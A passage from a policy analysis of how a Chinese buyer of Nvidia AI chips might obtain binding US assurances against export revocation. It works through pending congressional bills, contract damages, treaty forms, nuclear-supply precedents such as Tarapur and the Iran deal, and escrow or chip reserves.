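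Verification would help establish the customer's conduct, at least past and present. It wouldn't help with the lead in computing power, because every chip sold to China narrows that lead a little. An official who read the clause strictly could never certify a large sale, however well the customer behaved.

The April text would also cancel every existing licence for such chips on the day the bill became law. BIS would then have to refuse all new applications until two weeks after the Commerce Department sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race, and the text sets no deadline for that strategy. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reprints a July summary from the bill's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks. The summary doesn't mention the cancellation, so negotiators may have dropped it. If the cancellation survives, Congress will cut buyers off, as BIS has done twice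 since 2022.

The April text has a flat ban on chips well above the H200's speed, and on any data-centre chip that first went on sale after 1 January 2026 and has at least about 30% of the H200's speed. A buyer could therefore get only ageing models. The defence-bill version limits the ban to 18 months, down from two years in an earlier draft, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026).

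The House wanted Congress to be able to block individual sales. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) compares the original House bill to the oversight of arms sales. Representative Brian Mast's amendment to the defence bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would let Congress stop a licence by passing a joint resolution within the 30 days. The president can veto such a resolution. Trump vetoed three against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in 2019, and the Senate failed to override him.

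A buyer might see some benefit in this review, because a licence that Congress had examined and let pass would have more political backing than one that a single official had rushed through. But nothing in the text prevents BIS from revoking the licence immediately afterwards.

The Chip Security Act deals with verification itself. Representative Bill Huizenga's version, a separate *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would give Commerce a year to require that exported AI chips have some means of detecting diversion, such as location signals or audits at the customer's site. Commerce could also keep a register of where each chip is and who uses it. In return, the text offers the buyer only a report in which Commerce may recommend "more flexibility" over where such chips can go. The preamble to an earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives'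 *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), went further and mentioned larger shipments, but to international partners.

The third bill, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines. This would make Chinese chips harder to produce, so a buyer that accepted American chips would be more dependent on them.

One clause promises access to those who comply. Under the AI OVERWATCH Act, a "trusted United States person" could send advanced chips to its own data centres abroad without the usual licence if it met security standards, checked its customers and passed yearly audits. The chips couldn't go to China, and owners based in countries such as China could hold no more than 10% of the company. Congress has therefore drafted an exchange of access for verification with American companies, but no clause in these texts offers the same to a Chinese buyer.

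### What a binding statute could contain

A statute meant to reassure a buyer could start by replacing "may" with "shall", so that BIS would have to grant a licence within a fixed time if the buyer met listed conditions, such as passing an inspection and keeping an up-to-date register of chips. An inspector would have to be able to verify each condition. A condition such as "the sale is in the national interest" would give officials back their discretion over the licence. Congress would also have to lift the exemption from court review for these licences, since otherwise nobody could enforce the duty.

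American law already has duties of this kind. Companies that lease the seabed for oil must submit an exploration plan, and the Interior Department must approve it within 30 days if it meets the statutory requirements. Mobil and Marathon paid $156 million for leases off North Carolina on that basis. In 1990, just as the companies were submitting a plan, Congress passed a law that barred approval for at least 13 months. Congress could do this because the duty to approve bound only the department.

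Congress could also make withdrawal harder than approval. Under the Trade Sanctions Reform Act of 2000, a president who wants to impose a new unilateral embargo on food or medicine must generally report to Congress 60 days beforehand and get a joint resolution approving it. The embargo then expires after two years unless Congress renews it. This reverses the AI OVERWATCH procedure, because the trade continues if Congress does nothing. The law makes an exception for goods under national security controls, and a chip version would have to omit that exception.

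A notice period would be easier to get through Congress than a ban on revocation. In the example, six months of guaranteed deliveries after a revocation would help the buyer as much as leftover chips worth half a year's benefit. This would raise the highest yearly revocation risk the buyer can accept from 26% to about 31%. The supplier would want to cap deliveries during the notice period, because the buyer would otherwise order everything it could.

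Emergency powers could undo all of these protections. IEEPA lets the president prohibit exports after declaring an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary foreign threat, and courts rarely question the declaration. To prevent that, Congress would have to explicitly exclude the protected sales from IEEPA. It did so for books, films and other informational materials in 1988, and federal judges relied partly on that exclusion when they blocked Trump's 2020 IEEPA orders against the Chinese-owned app TikTok.

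In 2024 Congress passed a law that required TikTok's owner to sell the app or face a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld it. An exclusion can restrain a president, but a later Congress can repeal it or legislate around it. The only sure obstacle is that repeal takes both houses and either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority.

That obstacle is still useful, because the buyer in the example needs only a revocation risk below 26% a year, not an unbreakable promise. Since October 2022 Congress has passed no law cancelling chip sales to China, while BIS has twice withdrawn permission for them. Four years without such a law don't show that Congress is dependable, because a gap that long would be fairly likely even if it passed one every few years. The pending bills also suggest that Congress is now more hostile to these sales than the White House is.

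### Damages for breaking the promise

When Congress repeals a law, the government owes compensation only if it is liable for breaking a promise. An export licence creates no such liability. In 1994 President Clinton banned imports of Chinese weapons and ammunition, and importers who already held permits sued for compensation. They lost in 1996 because their permits had always been revocable. Section 750.8 makes export licences revocable too, so a chip exporter's claim would probably fail for the same reason.

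The buyer would therefore need a contract with the US government. Officials generally can't promise open-ended payments without money from Congress, so Congress would have to authorise the contract.

*United States v. Winstar* (1996) shows what such a contract could achieve. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by letting them count an accounting item called goodwill towards the capital they had to hold. In 1989 Congress largely ended this, which left some of the banks with too little capital. The Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages. In the main opinion, Justice Souter read the contracts as leaving Congress free to change the rules but promising to cover the banks' losses if it did.

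Mobil and Marathon won on similar grounds in 2000 and got their $156 million back. They didn't get the oil.

The government's best defence would be the sovereign acts doctrine, under which it doesn't owe damages when a "public and general" act prevents it from performing a contract. The leading case, Horowitz v. United States (1925), is uncomfortably similar to a chip deal. Horowitz had bought silk from the Army's Ordnance Department, and another part of the government then embargoed silk shipments by rail freight. The price fell before he got his goods. The Supreme Court denied him damages because the embargo applied to everyone.

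The defence failed in *Winstar*, but the justices in the majority didn't agree on why. Souter stressed that the 1989 law had largely served to free the government from its own promises. A letter cancelling one buyer's chips would resemble that law, whereas a rule against all sales to China would be more like the silk embargo. A well-drafted contract would therefore state that the United States pays if access ends for any reason other than the buyer's breach, including a general law or an emergency order.

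To work out how large the payment would have to be, suppose the supplier in the example has a discount factor of 0.6, at which revoking leaves it $12.5 billion better off. The buyer's discount factor stays at 0.9, and the supplier pays as soon as access ends.

| Damages, $ billion | Supplier's advantage from keeping the deal, $ billion | Highest yearly revocation risk the buyer can accept |
| --- | --- | --- |
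| 0 | −12.5 | 26% |
| 5 | −7.5 | 31% |
| 12.5 | 0 | 44% |
| 20 | +7.5 | 78% |
| 30 | +17.5 | Any |

A sum of $12.5 billion gives the supplier just enough reason to keep its promise, while $30 billion covers everything the buyer can't otherwise recover, so the buyer can sign without trusting the supplier at all.

Congress seems very unlikely to agree to owe China $30 billion, but it might accept payments to Nvidia instead. A 1981 law already provides for compensating American farmers if the government singles out their crops in certain embargoes. The Treasury would pay the same amount either way, though a president may mind paying an American company much less than paying Beijing. The buyer would gain only if its contract required Nvidia to pass on some of the money.

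The table also assumes immediate payment, but American courts are slow. Glendale Federal, one of the banks in *Winstar*, secured about $381 million in 2004, fifteen years after Congress changed the law. If the supplier paid $12.5 billion after fifteen years without interest, the award would be worth about $2.6 billion to the buyer on the day access ended. Officials with a discount factor of 0.6 would weigh it as a cost of about $6 million. Interest would raise both figures, but the Court of Federal Claims, which hears these cases, can award it only if a contract or statute provides for it.

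A Chinese company might not be able to sue the US government in the Court of Federal Claims. It can do so only if China lets Americans bring similar claims against the Chinese government, and the court generally can't hear claims that depend on a treaty. A chip deal written as a treaty would therefore need a separate contract or somewhere else to take disputes. Iran, for example, took a claim to an international tribunal in The Hague over $400 million it had paid the United States before its 1979 revolution for weapons it never received. It settled the claim in 2016 and got the money back with $1.3 billion in interest.

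## Binding the supplier through an international agreement

Iran could take its claim to The Hague because it and the United States had agreed in 1981 to set up the tribunal. A chip buyer could likewise ask for an agreement between governments, which the United States would have to honour under international law even if Congress changed its mind. The closest precedents are several nuclear deals in which the United States offered fuel, reactors or relief from sanctions to a state that let inspectors in.

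### Who must agree, and who can leave

The weakest form is a political understanding. A president can make one alone and drop it alone, and the other side has no legal claim if he does. An executive agreement is binding under international law but doesn't need the two-thirds majority in the Senate that a treaty needs. The president can make one on his own authority (a sole executive agreement) or ask both houses of Congress to approve it by ordinary majorities (a congressional-executive agreement). Mulligan (2023), in *International Law and Agreements*, explains how each form ends and how it ranks against American statutes:

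| Form | Who must agree on the American side | Who can end it | Rank in American courts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Political understanding | The president | The president | None |
| Sole executive agreement | The president | The president | Below statutes on matters that belong to Congress |
| Congressional-executive agreement | The president and both houses | Disputed; in the executive's view the president, unless Congress has restricted him | Equal to a statute |
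| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of the Senate | In practice the president | Equal to a statute, if courts can apply it directly |

The Constitution gives Congress power over foreign trade, so a sole executive agreement would give a chip buyer little protection in American courts. In 1953 a federal appeals court refused to enforce such an agreement with Canada on the potato trade because it conflicted with a statute.

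A treaty is the hardest of these agreements to make, but a president can withdraw from one without Congress. In the nineteenth century presidents usually ended treaties together with Congress, but since Franklin Roosevelt's time they have mostly acted alone. When Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding whether he could do so on his own. In 2020 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind the executive but not the courts, concluded that only the president may decide to leave a treaty. It also concluded that Congress could not require 120 days' notice before he left the Open Skies Treaty on surveillance flights.

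The same office had been more cautious about congressional-executive agreements, which Congress approves by statute. In 2018 it advised that Trump could leave the North American Free Trade Agreement because the statute approving it hadn't restricted withdrawal. By that reasoning, Congress could approve a chip agreement with a statute that restricts withdrawal. The agreement might then be harder to leave than a treaty, though no court has confirmed this.

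Neither form protects the buyer from Congress. If a statute and a treaty conflict, American courts apply whichever is more recent. In 1986 Congress overrode President Reagan's veto and ordered the government to end an air services agreement with South Africa. If Congress passed the AI OVERWATCH Act after a chip treaty took effect, American officials would have to follow the Act.

The United States would then be in breach of international law, since under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties a state can't use its own statutes as an excuse for breaking a treaty. (China has joined the convention, and although the United States hasn't, its courts and executive treat most of it as binding custom.) The buyer might still get nothing, because an international court can hear a case only if both governments have accepted its jurisdiction, and in 2008 the US Supreme Court held that a judgment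 of the International Court of Justice had no direct force in American courts.

### Notice, breach and national security

Withdrawal clauses usually require notice. If deliveries were guaranteed for a year after notice, the buyer in the example could accept a yearly revocation risk of up to about 39%.

A notice period does less to change the supplier's decision. At a discount factor of 0.6, revoking at once leaves the supplier $12.5 billion better off. If it has to wait a year and the deal runs normally in the meantime, its gains and losses all come a year later, so revoking is worth 0.6 × 12.5, or $7.5 billion, and the supplier still prefers to revoke. It would prefer to keep the deal only if the buyer used the year to prepare so well that the gain from cutting it off fell from $20 billion to below $7.5 billion.

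A notice period helps most when a president is about to leave office. The law under which the United States joined the World Health Organization requires a year's notice of withdrawal. Trump gave notice in 2020, and Joe Biden cancelled it before it took effect. Trump gave notice again on his first day back in office in January 2025, which left him enough time to complete the withdrawal. A one-year notice clause in a chip agreement would stop a president in his last year from completing a withdrawal that his successor opposed, but it wouldn't stop a new president.

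A state can also stop performing its obligations if the other side commits a material breach, which the Vienna Convention defines as repudiating the agreement or violating a provision essential to its purpose. The injured side may then suspend or end all or part of a two-party agreement. In a chip deal, the supplier could stop deliveries if the buyer hid a data centre, and the buyer could stop inspections if the supplier stopped delivering chips. Both sides have the same legal remedy, but the buyer can't take back what the inspectors have already seen.

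A national-security exception can override all of these rules. The main trade agreement of the World Trade Organization (WTO) lets a government take action it considers necessary for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including an emergency in international relations. When China complained to the WTO about the American chip controls in December 2022, the United States replied that they were a matter of national security and not for the WTO to judge. WTO panels have held since 2019 that they can review such claims, but the United States rejects those rulings. Its refusal to approve new judges has also left the WTO without a working appeals body, so a government that loses can block a ruling by appealing.

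A chip agreement with the same security exception would bind the United States to very little, because the United States has cited security every time it has tightened chip controls. The buyer would want the agreement to list the events that justify stopping exports, such as an armed attack, and to require compensation if the supplier stopped them for any other security reason. American negotiators would probably resist these terms more than anything else in the deal.

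### Tarapur: American fuel for inspected reactors

The Tarapur nuclear power station, near Bombay, has two reactors made by the American company General Electric. On 8 August 1963 the United States agreed to sell India all the enriched uranium the station would need for thirty years, and India agreed to use no other fuel there. India also accepted inspections, which the two governments handed over in 1971 to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspectorate in Vienna. The IAEA's *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement Relating to the Bilateral Agreement* (1971) reproduces both agreements.

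The 1963 agreement explicitly tied inspection to supply. India stated that it accepted controls on the equipment because the station would use only American fuel. If India broke the inspection terms and didn't correct the breach within a reasonable time, the United States could end the agreement and demand the fuel and equipment back. The agreement gave India no matching remedy if the fuel stopped. India couldn't build up a large reserve either, because the agreement limited its stock to one full load plus whatever both sides thought necessary to run the station efficiently.

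In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, and American heavy water had most likely gone into it. India called the explosion peaceful. India hadn't used Tarapur's fuel or broken the 1963 agreement, but four years earlier the United States had told it in writing that American materials were not for explosives.

Fuel deliveries began to fall behind schedule in 1975, when the United States changed its internal procedures. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of March 1978 then barred fuel exports to countries like India unless they opened all their nuclear facilities to inspection. The 1963 agreement had required inspections only for Tarapur and its fuel. The Act gave existing customers two years to comply, but India refused.

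India had applied for one year's fuel in September 1978 and for another year's in August 1979. The Act's stricter rule applied to applications filed after 10 September 1979 and to exports that "would occur" after 10 March 1980. In May 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the agency that licenses nuclear exports, treated the March date as absolute and declined to approve either shipment. The State Department's lawyers disagreed, arguing that India had applied in time and that the shipments were late only because the American government had taken so long. By then the station was running below capacity to save fuel.

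A chip buyer could easily end up in the same position. It might meet every condition on the day it applied for a licence and still be refused because the supplier's departments didn't decide until after the rules had changed.

Carter overruled the commission in June 1980, and Congress had the right to overrule him. The U.S. Senate's *The Issue of Whether to Ship Nuclear Fuel to India* (1980) records two days of hearings on the question. Senator John Glenn thought it would be very hard to refuse any other country after making an exception for India. Henry Rowen, a Stanford professor, pointed out that Tarapur's used fuel contained more than 1,000 kilograms of plutonium, and he called it blackmail for India to say it could use this material as it liked if supplies stopped.

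The State Department saw the same threat as a reason to ship the fuel. It warned that India might send the inspectors away, which no country had ever done, and that the Soviet Union had offered to replace the Americans. Carter similarly said that shipping the fuel would keep India from claiming that the United States had broken the agreement and so released India from its own obligations. The House voted 298 to 98 to block the shipments, but the Senate allowed them, 48 to 46, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note*.

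Only one of the two shipments arrived. In April 1981 India's foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, told the Lok Sabha, India's lower house, that in talks that month American officials had offered no hope of further fuel and had suggested ending the agreement amicably (*Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement*, 1981). Rao insisted that a 1978 American law couldn't change a 1963 agreement that had the force of a treaty. He was right about international law, but American officials still had to follow the 1978 law.

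In July 1982 the United States proposed that France supply the fuel instead, with the rest of the 1963 agreement unchanged. This kept the inspectors at Tarapur without breaking the 1978 Act. France then asked for inspections to continue after the agreement expired in 1993. Rao told the upper house in October that India would never accept this, according to the Rajya Sabha's *Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant* (1982). The two countries announced a deal in November, as ThePrint recounts, and French fuel arrived in May 1983.

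The Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur* (1984) argued that India was already in breach because it denied having any duties after 1993. In 1993, India accepted a new inspection agreement for the station, and later bought fuel from China and Russia.

Making the 1963 agreement a Senate-approved treaty wouldn't have kept American fuel flowing, because the 1978 Act would still have overridden it. But the agreement was legally binding, which helped India by giving it grounds to say that an American breach would end the inspections. Carter took that claim seriously enough to fight Congress over it. He would have had one less reason to do so if the promise had been merely political.

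A chip buyer would have fewer alternatives than India did. Several countries could make Tarapur's fuel, but no supplier beyond the reach of the United States makes chips as good as Nvidia's. The buyer's threat to end inspections would also weaken over time, because delivered chips are out of date within several years. India's threat kept its force because plutonium stays dangerous for thousands of years, and the United States wanted inspectors at Tarapur long after it had stopped selling fuel. But a cut-off would give a chip buyer more time, because chips keep working without new supplies, while a reactor without new fuel eventually stops.

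### What India asked for the second time

When the two countries negotiated a new nuclear agreement, India tried to get what it had lacked at Tarapur. They published the text in August 2007, in the U.S. Department of State's *U.S and India Release Text of 123 Agreement* (2007). India promised to keep its civilian nuclear facilities under inspection permanently. In return the United States undertook to:

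- support an Indian fuel reserve large enough to guard against disruption over the lifetime of the reactors
- help India negotiate a fuel supply agreement with the IAEA
- call together other suppliers, such as Russia, France and Britain, to restore the supply if it failed anyway

The text also mentions, but does not define, "corrective measures" that India may take if foreign fuel supplies stop. The Carnegie Endowment's *Minding the Gaps* (2008) suggests that India meant a right to run the reactors on its own uninspected fuel.

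Several of the other clauses would suit a chip deal. If a government can't process a licence application within two months, it must explain why if asked, and after a refusal or a delay of more than four months the other side can demand urgent talks. Either government can end the agreement with a year's notice but must give its reasons and hold consultations. To take back equipment it supplied, it must first pay the fair market value and the costs of removal. The Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Indian Nuclear Deal Advances* notes that the fuel assurances and a warning about the "profound implications" of demanding equipment back were unusual for an American nuclear agreement.

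These protections were weaker than they looked. In his September 2008 *Message to the Congress Transmitting the Proposed Agreement for Cooperation*, Bush (2008) described the fuel assurances as political commitments that the agreement recorded but didn't make legally binding. He added that the agreement didn't compel any particular cooperation, and that a government seeking to leave could stop cooperating immediately if it decided that consultations had failed. Fuel supplies could therefore end before the year's notice ran out.

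Varadarajan (2008), an Indian journalist, reported that Washington had weakened its assurances. A month later he criticised the Indian government for keeping silent about it, and quoted a 1991 State Department analysis of the difference between legal and political promises. According to that analysis, international law has no rules on complying with or withdrawing from a political undertaking. When Bush signed the law approving the agreement in October, he said that it didn't change the fuel commitments "as recorded" in the text. His statement didn't resolve the dispute, which was about what the text had recorded.

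The two governments also disagreed about when the assurances applied. American officials told Congress that the assurances covered only disruptions that weren't India's fault, so they wouldn't protect India if it tested another nuclear weapon. Indian ministers told their parliament that the agreement left India free to test and protected its reactors if cooperation ended. The head of India's Atomic Energy Commission said the Americans couldn't stop cooperating abruptly, while American officials said they could give notice and stop on the same day. Vague wording made the agreement easier to sign, but in a crisis each side would have accused the other of breaking it.

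In its 2010 agreement with India on how India could reprocess used nuclear fuel, the United States kept a similar way out. Chellaney (2010), in *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement*, objected that Washington could unilaterally suspend its consent on national-security grounds, and compared this with what had happened at Tarapur.

Nobody has tested the fuel assurances, because American companies haven't built a reactor in India under the agreement. Binding assurances would have given India a legal claim, but India probably gained more from an exemption the United States helped it win in 2008 from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear export rules. The exemption let India buy uranium from several countries, so it no longer depends on one government's promise.

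That is difficult to copy for chips. Washington would have to let China buy chipmaking machines from other countries, which the MATCH Act is meant to prevent. A reserve wouldn't work as well for chips, because they lose much of their value after a few years in storage, while uranium keeps for decades (the international fuel bank in Kazakhstan relies on this). The compensation clause would be easier to copy, because a buyer could demand payment for data centres left without the chips they were designed for.

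### Reactors for North Korea

The Agreed Framework of October 1994 was a political understanding. North Korea promised to freeze and eventually dismantle its plutonium reactors under IAEA inspection. The United States promised to reduce trade barriers and to arrange two modern power reactors by a target date of 2003, along with 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was running. President Clinton wrote that he would use the full powers of his office to get the reactors built, subject to the approval of Congress, but his party lost control of both houses weeks later.

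The inspectors confirmed the freeze. Congress was slow to provide money, and some of the oil arrived late. Washington didn't substantially ease its sanctions until 2000. Builders didn't pour the first concrete for the reactors until August 2002, when the project was many years behind schedule.

That October American officials accused North Korea of running a secret programme to enrich uranium. Such a programme broke North Korea's promise in the framework to carry out a 1992 declaration with South Korea that banned enrichment plants. The United States and its partners stopped delivering oil. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and restarted its reactor.

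A treaty might have made the American side more punctual if Congress had approved the money along with it, but the Senate of 1995 would hardly have given it a two-thirds majority. Nor would it have stopped North Korea from enriching uranium, since the country was already cheating on a treaty it had joined. Chips are easier to deliver than reactors because Nvidia already makes them and the buyer pays, so a supplier would have little excuse for running years late. The inspections are a closer parallel. They covered the declared plutonium sites while North Korea worked on uranium elsewhere, and inspectors who can visit only listed data centres would likewise miss work done at unlisted ones.

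### The Iran deal and the guarantee it lacked

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. It removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia and accepted unusually thorough inspections. The main relief began in January 2016, after the IAEA confirmed these steps.

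The American commitments in the Iran nuclear deal had very little legal backing. The State Department told Congress that the deal was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement, and that nobody had signed it. President Obama suspended the most important sanctions with waivers, which he and his successors had to renew every few months. The deal called for the president to ask Congress to repeal the sanctions only after eight years. A later president could therefore end the relief by not renewing the waivers. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke such a deal "with the stroke of a pen".

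The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, although Iran twice went slightly over its heavy water allowance in 2016 and shipped the surplus abroad. The Trump administration certified to Congress in April and July 2017 that Iran was complying, but Trump withdrew from the deal on 8 May 2018. He objected that the limits would expire and that the deal didn't cover Iran's missiles or its conduct in the region, which Iran had never agreed to change. The United States restored its sanctions in two stages by November, and large European companies left Iran although their governments still supported the deal.

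Iran stayed within the limits for another year, then gradually began to exceed them. When talks on reviving the deal began in 2021, Iran demanded a guarantee that no future president would leave it. The Biden administration replied that it couldn't legally give one, because a president can't bind his successor through a political understanding. It could promise only that the United States would stay in as long as Biden was president and Iran complied. Iranian negotiators reportedly also sought protection that didn't depend on American law, such as storing advanced centrifuges in Iran instead of destroying them. The talks failed in 2022.

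Obama couldn't have made the Iran nuclear deal a treaty, since that needs the votes of 67 senators and only 42 backed the deal in the key vote of September 2015. Even a treaty might not have helped, as another case from 2018 suggests. A ratified treaty of friendship from 1955 allowed either Iran or the United States to take a dispute to the International Court of Justice. Iran sued over the sanctions the United States was reimposing, and on 3 October the court ordered exemptions for medicines, food and parts for civil aircraft. The United States announced the same day that it was ending the treaty. The case continued, but most of the sanctions stayed in place.

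A congressional-executive agreement that repealed the sanctions would have protected Iran better. Trump would then have had to persuade Congress to restore them or find another legal basis, such as his emergency powers, instead of letting waivers lapse. Obama didn't have the votes for such an agreement either. Iran's experience gives a chip buyer reason to ask what keeps a deal in force from one year to the next. If someone in Washington has to sign new licences every few months, the president can end the deal without appearing to break it.

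The legal form also determined who could punish whom. A Security Council resolution let any remaining participant restore the old UN sanctions on Iran, and no Council member could veto this. The United States tried to use this power in 2020, but 13 of the Council's 15 members objected, mostly because it had left the deal. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA. Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, then restored the sanctions in September, although Iran, Russia and China reject the move as invalid. Iran had no comparable power to punish the United States for leaving and could only stop complying itself.

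Iran gained more leverage from ceasing to comply than a chip buyer would. Iran could rebuild what it had given up, and by April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, far above the deal's limit of 3.67%. A buyer that had disclosed its data centres couldn't make them secret again. But the buyer would keep the chips already delivered, whereas much of Iran's relief consisted of future oil sales and investment, which it lost when the sanctions returned.

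## Placing chips, money or keys with a third party

Escrow could protect a chip buyer if a later American government regrets the deal. The supplier hands goods, money or keys to a third party, which releases them when agreed conditions hold, so the later government would not control that part of the deal. Iran's negotiators reportedly wanted similar protection when they sought to store centrifuges at home, because they could then restart them without American permission.

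### What the holder has to do

The United States and Iran used escrow in January 1981, in the settlement that created the tribunal in The Hague. Iran held 52 American hostages, the United States had frozen Iranian assets, and neither wanted to move first. The United States transferred almost $8 billion of the frozen money to an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. When Algeria certified that the hostages had left Iran, the Algerian central bank released the money. About $2.9 billion went to Iran, and the rest paid or secured Iran's debts to foreign banks.

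A holder has to keep the asset safe, judge whether the conditions have been met, and release the asset even if the supplier objects. Algeria could do all three because the money was in a major central bank, anyone could see whether the hostages had flown out of Iran, and the release needed no further American signature. Qatar held $6 billion for Iran in 2023 but failed at the release, because it gave in to American pressure to freeze the money.

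A breach of a chip deal would be harder to establish than a plane's departure. The supplier might say that the buyer had hidden a data centre, the buyer would deny it, and the inspectors might not be sure. The outcome would then depend largely on what the contract requires the holder to do when a breach is uncertain. If the holder must release the asset unless inspectors find a breach, an unresolved dispute favours the buyer. If the holder must wait for a clean report, the supplier can block the release by raising new questions.

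The third parties in today's chip deals aren't independent enough to hold chips, money or keys. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying The Stack* (2026) discloses that the consultancy oversees security for AI chips at a Saudi university, a role that requires US Commerce Department approval. A firm in that position could hardly release anything against the US government's wishes.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, mention a third party that would act like an escrow provider, but it would make states share AI models rather than chips. Engineers have also published designs for chips whose keys several parties control, which is close to escrow. The ideas of a chip reserve and a bond for chip access, by contrast, are inferences from nuclear fuel supply and commercial contracts.

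### The uranium bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA owns a reserve of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in eastern Kazakhstan. That is about enough for one full load of a typical large reactor. The agency's board approved the reserve in December 2010, and the Kazakh company Kazatomprom and the French company Orano filled it in 2019. The IAEA says donors, including the United States, the European Union and Kuwait, pledged $150 million to set it up and run it until 2036.

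Under the IAEA's conditions, a state can draw on the bank only if exceptional circumstances have interrupted its supply and it can't get fuel on the market, from another government or in any other way. The state must also pay in advance and have all its nuclear material under inspection, with no unresolved questions. India wouldn't qualify, because it keeps its military facilities closed to inspectors. The agency's director general decides, and the donors have no veto.

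The bank's main strength is that the IAEA owns the fuel, so a supplier that stops its own exports can't stop the bank's deliveries. But the fuel still has to leave Kazakhstan, which is landlocked, so the IAEA negotiated transit agreements with China and Russia as well as agreements with the Kazakh government and the plant. Russia keeps a larger reserve of 120 tonnes at home and has promised to supply it when the IAEA asks, but a state relying on that reserve would still have to trust Russia.

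No state has ever asked for fuel from the IAEA's bank in Kazakhstan, the plant's operator said in The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. The bank may have discouraged suppliers from cutting anyone off, but more likely states haven't asked because they could buy fuel elsewhere. Either way, nobody knows whether the IAEA would release the fuel quickly if a major power objected.

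### Chips lose value in storage

Stored chips soon fall behind newer ones, whereas uranium keeps for decades. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If this continues, the world's stock will soon grow at about the same rate, and a stored chip's share of it will fall by about 60% a year.

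At the start of 2026, the world's AI chips were equivalent to more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. A reserve of 100,000 H200s, which match the H100's speed, would have been about 0.67% of that total. It would have cost roughly $3 billion, twenty times what donors pledged for the uranium bank. If the total grew 2.5 times a year, the same reserve would make up 0.04% of it after three years. To keep the reserve's share constant, the holder would have to add the equivalent of 150,000 H200s in the first year and 375,000 in the second.

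In the running example, suppose a new reserve is worth a full year's benefit to the buyer, or $10 billion, and that this value falls in proportion with its share of world capacity. The table leaves out the cost of the reserve.

| Age of the reserve when access ends | Value to the buyer, $ billion | Highest yearly revocation risk the buyer can accept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New | 10 | 39% |
| 1 year | 4 | 30% |
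| 2 years | 1.6 | 27% |
| 3 years | 0.6 | 26% |
| No reserve | 0 | 26% |

This probably overstates the loss, since an old chip can still run whatever it ran before. But a buyer that wants to keep up with its rivals needs chips like theirs, and customers switch to newer chips quickly. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that by January 2026 the H100 brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, while the newer B300 brought in most of it.

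The holder could keep the reserve fresh by passing its oldest chips to the buyer as new ones arrive, but then every chip would reach the buyer late. With a reserve three months deep, a chip would lose about a fifth of its share of world capacity before anyone switched it on, and with one six months deep it would lose more than a third. (The H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong have been ageing in the same way, without insuring anyone against anything.)

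A chip taken out of storage also needs drivers, security updates and spare parts, and the US government could forbid Nvidia to provide them. In commercial software contracts, suppliers often deposit their source code with an agent, who gives it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the program. A similar arrangement would partly solve the problem, but Nvidia would be very reluctant to deposit software that helps keep customers from switching to its rivals, and the buyer would still need engineers who understood the code.

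### American jurisdiction over stored chips

Storing the chips abroad wouldn't put them beyond American law. US export rules apply to American goods wherever they are and to many foreign-made goods. Under the foreign direct product rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can control a chip made abroad if its production relied on certain American technology, software or equipment. The rule clearly covers Nvidia's chips, which Nvidia designs in the United States and TSMC makes in Taiwan. Even a chip designed elsewhere would be hard to make without falling under the rule, because the United States accounts for 41% of the value added in chipmaking equipment, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*.

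A holder in Switzerland would need a re-export licence to give the chips to a Chinese buyer, and BIS could refuse or revoke it. Since November 2026, even delivering the chips into storage with a holder in Singapore or Malaysia would need a BIS licence. Washington could also stop the reserve from filling up, because chips for China must first pass tests at an independent laboratory in the United States, as the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) notes. Congress may extend US control further. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes the bill's March 2026 text, which covers chips that move between foreign countries or change hands within one.

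The United States could grant the licence for the final release when it deposits the chips, and Congress could make that licence irrevocable by statute. The reserve would then be only as secure as that statute.

A holder that released the chips without a licence would risk being blacklisted by the US and losing access to dollars. A strong host government can help it resist, as Britain and France did in 1982 when they told their firms to defy Reagan's ban on supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. But large European companies left Iran in 2018 under threat of US sanctions, even though their governments wanted the nuclear deal to survive. An international organisation has legal immunities that a company lacks, but the US can still sanction its officials, as it did in 2025 with the prosecutor and several judges of the International Criminal Court.

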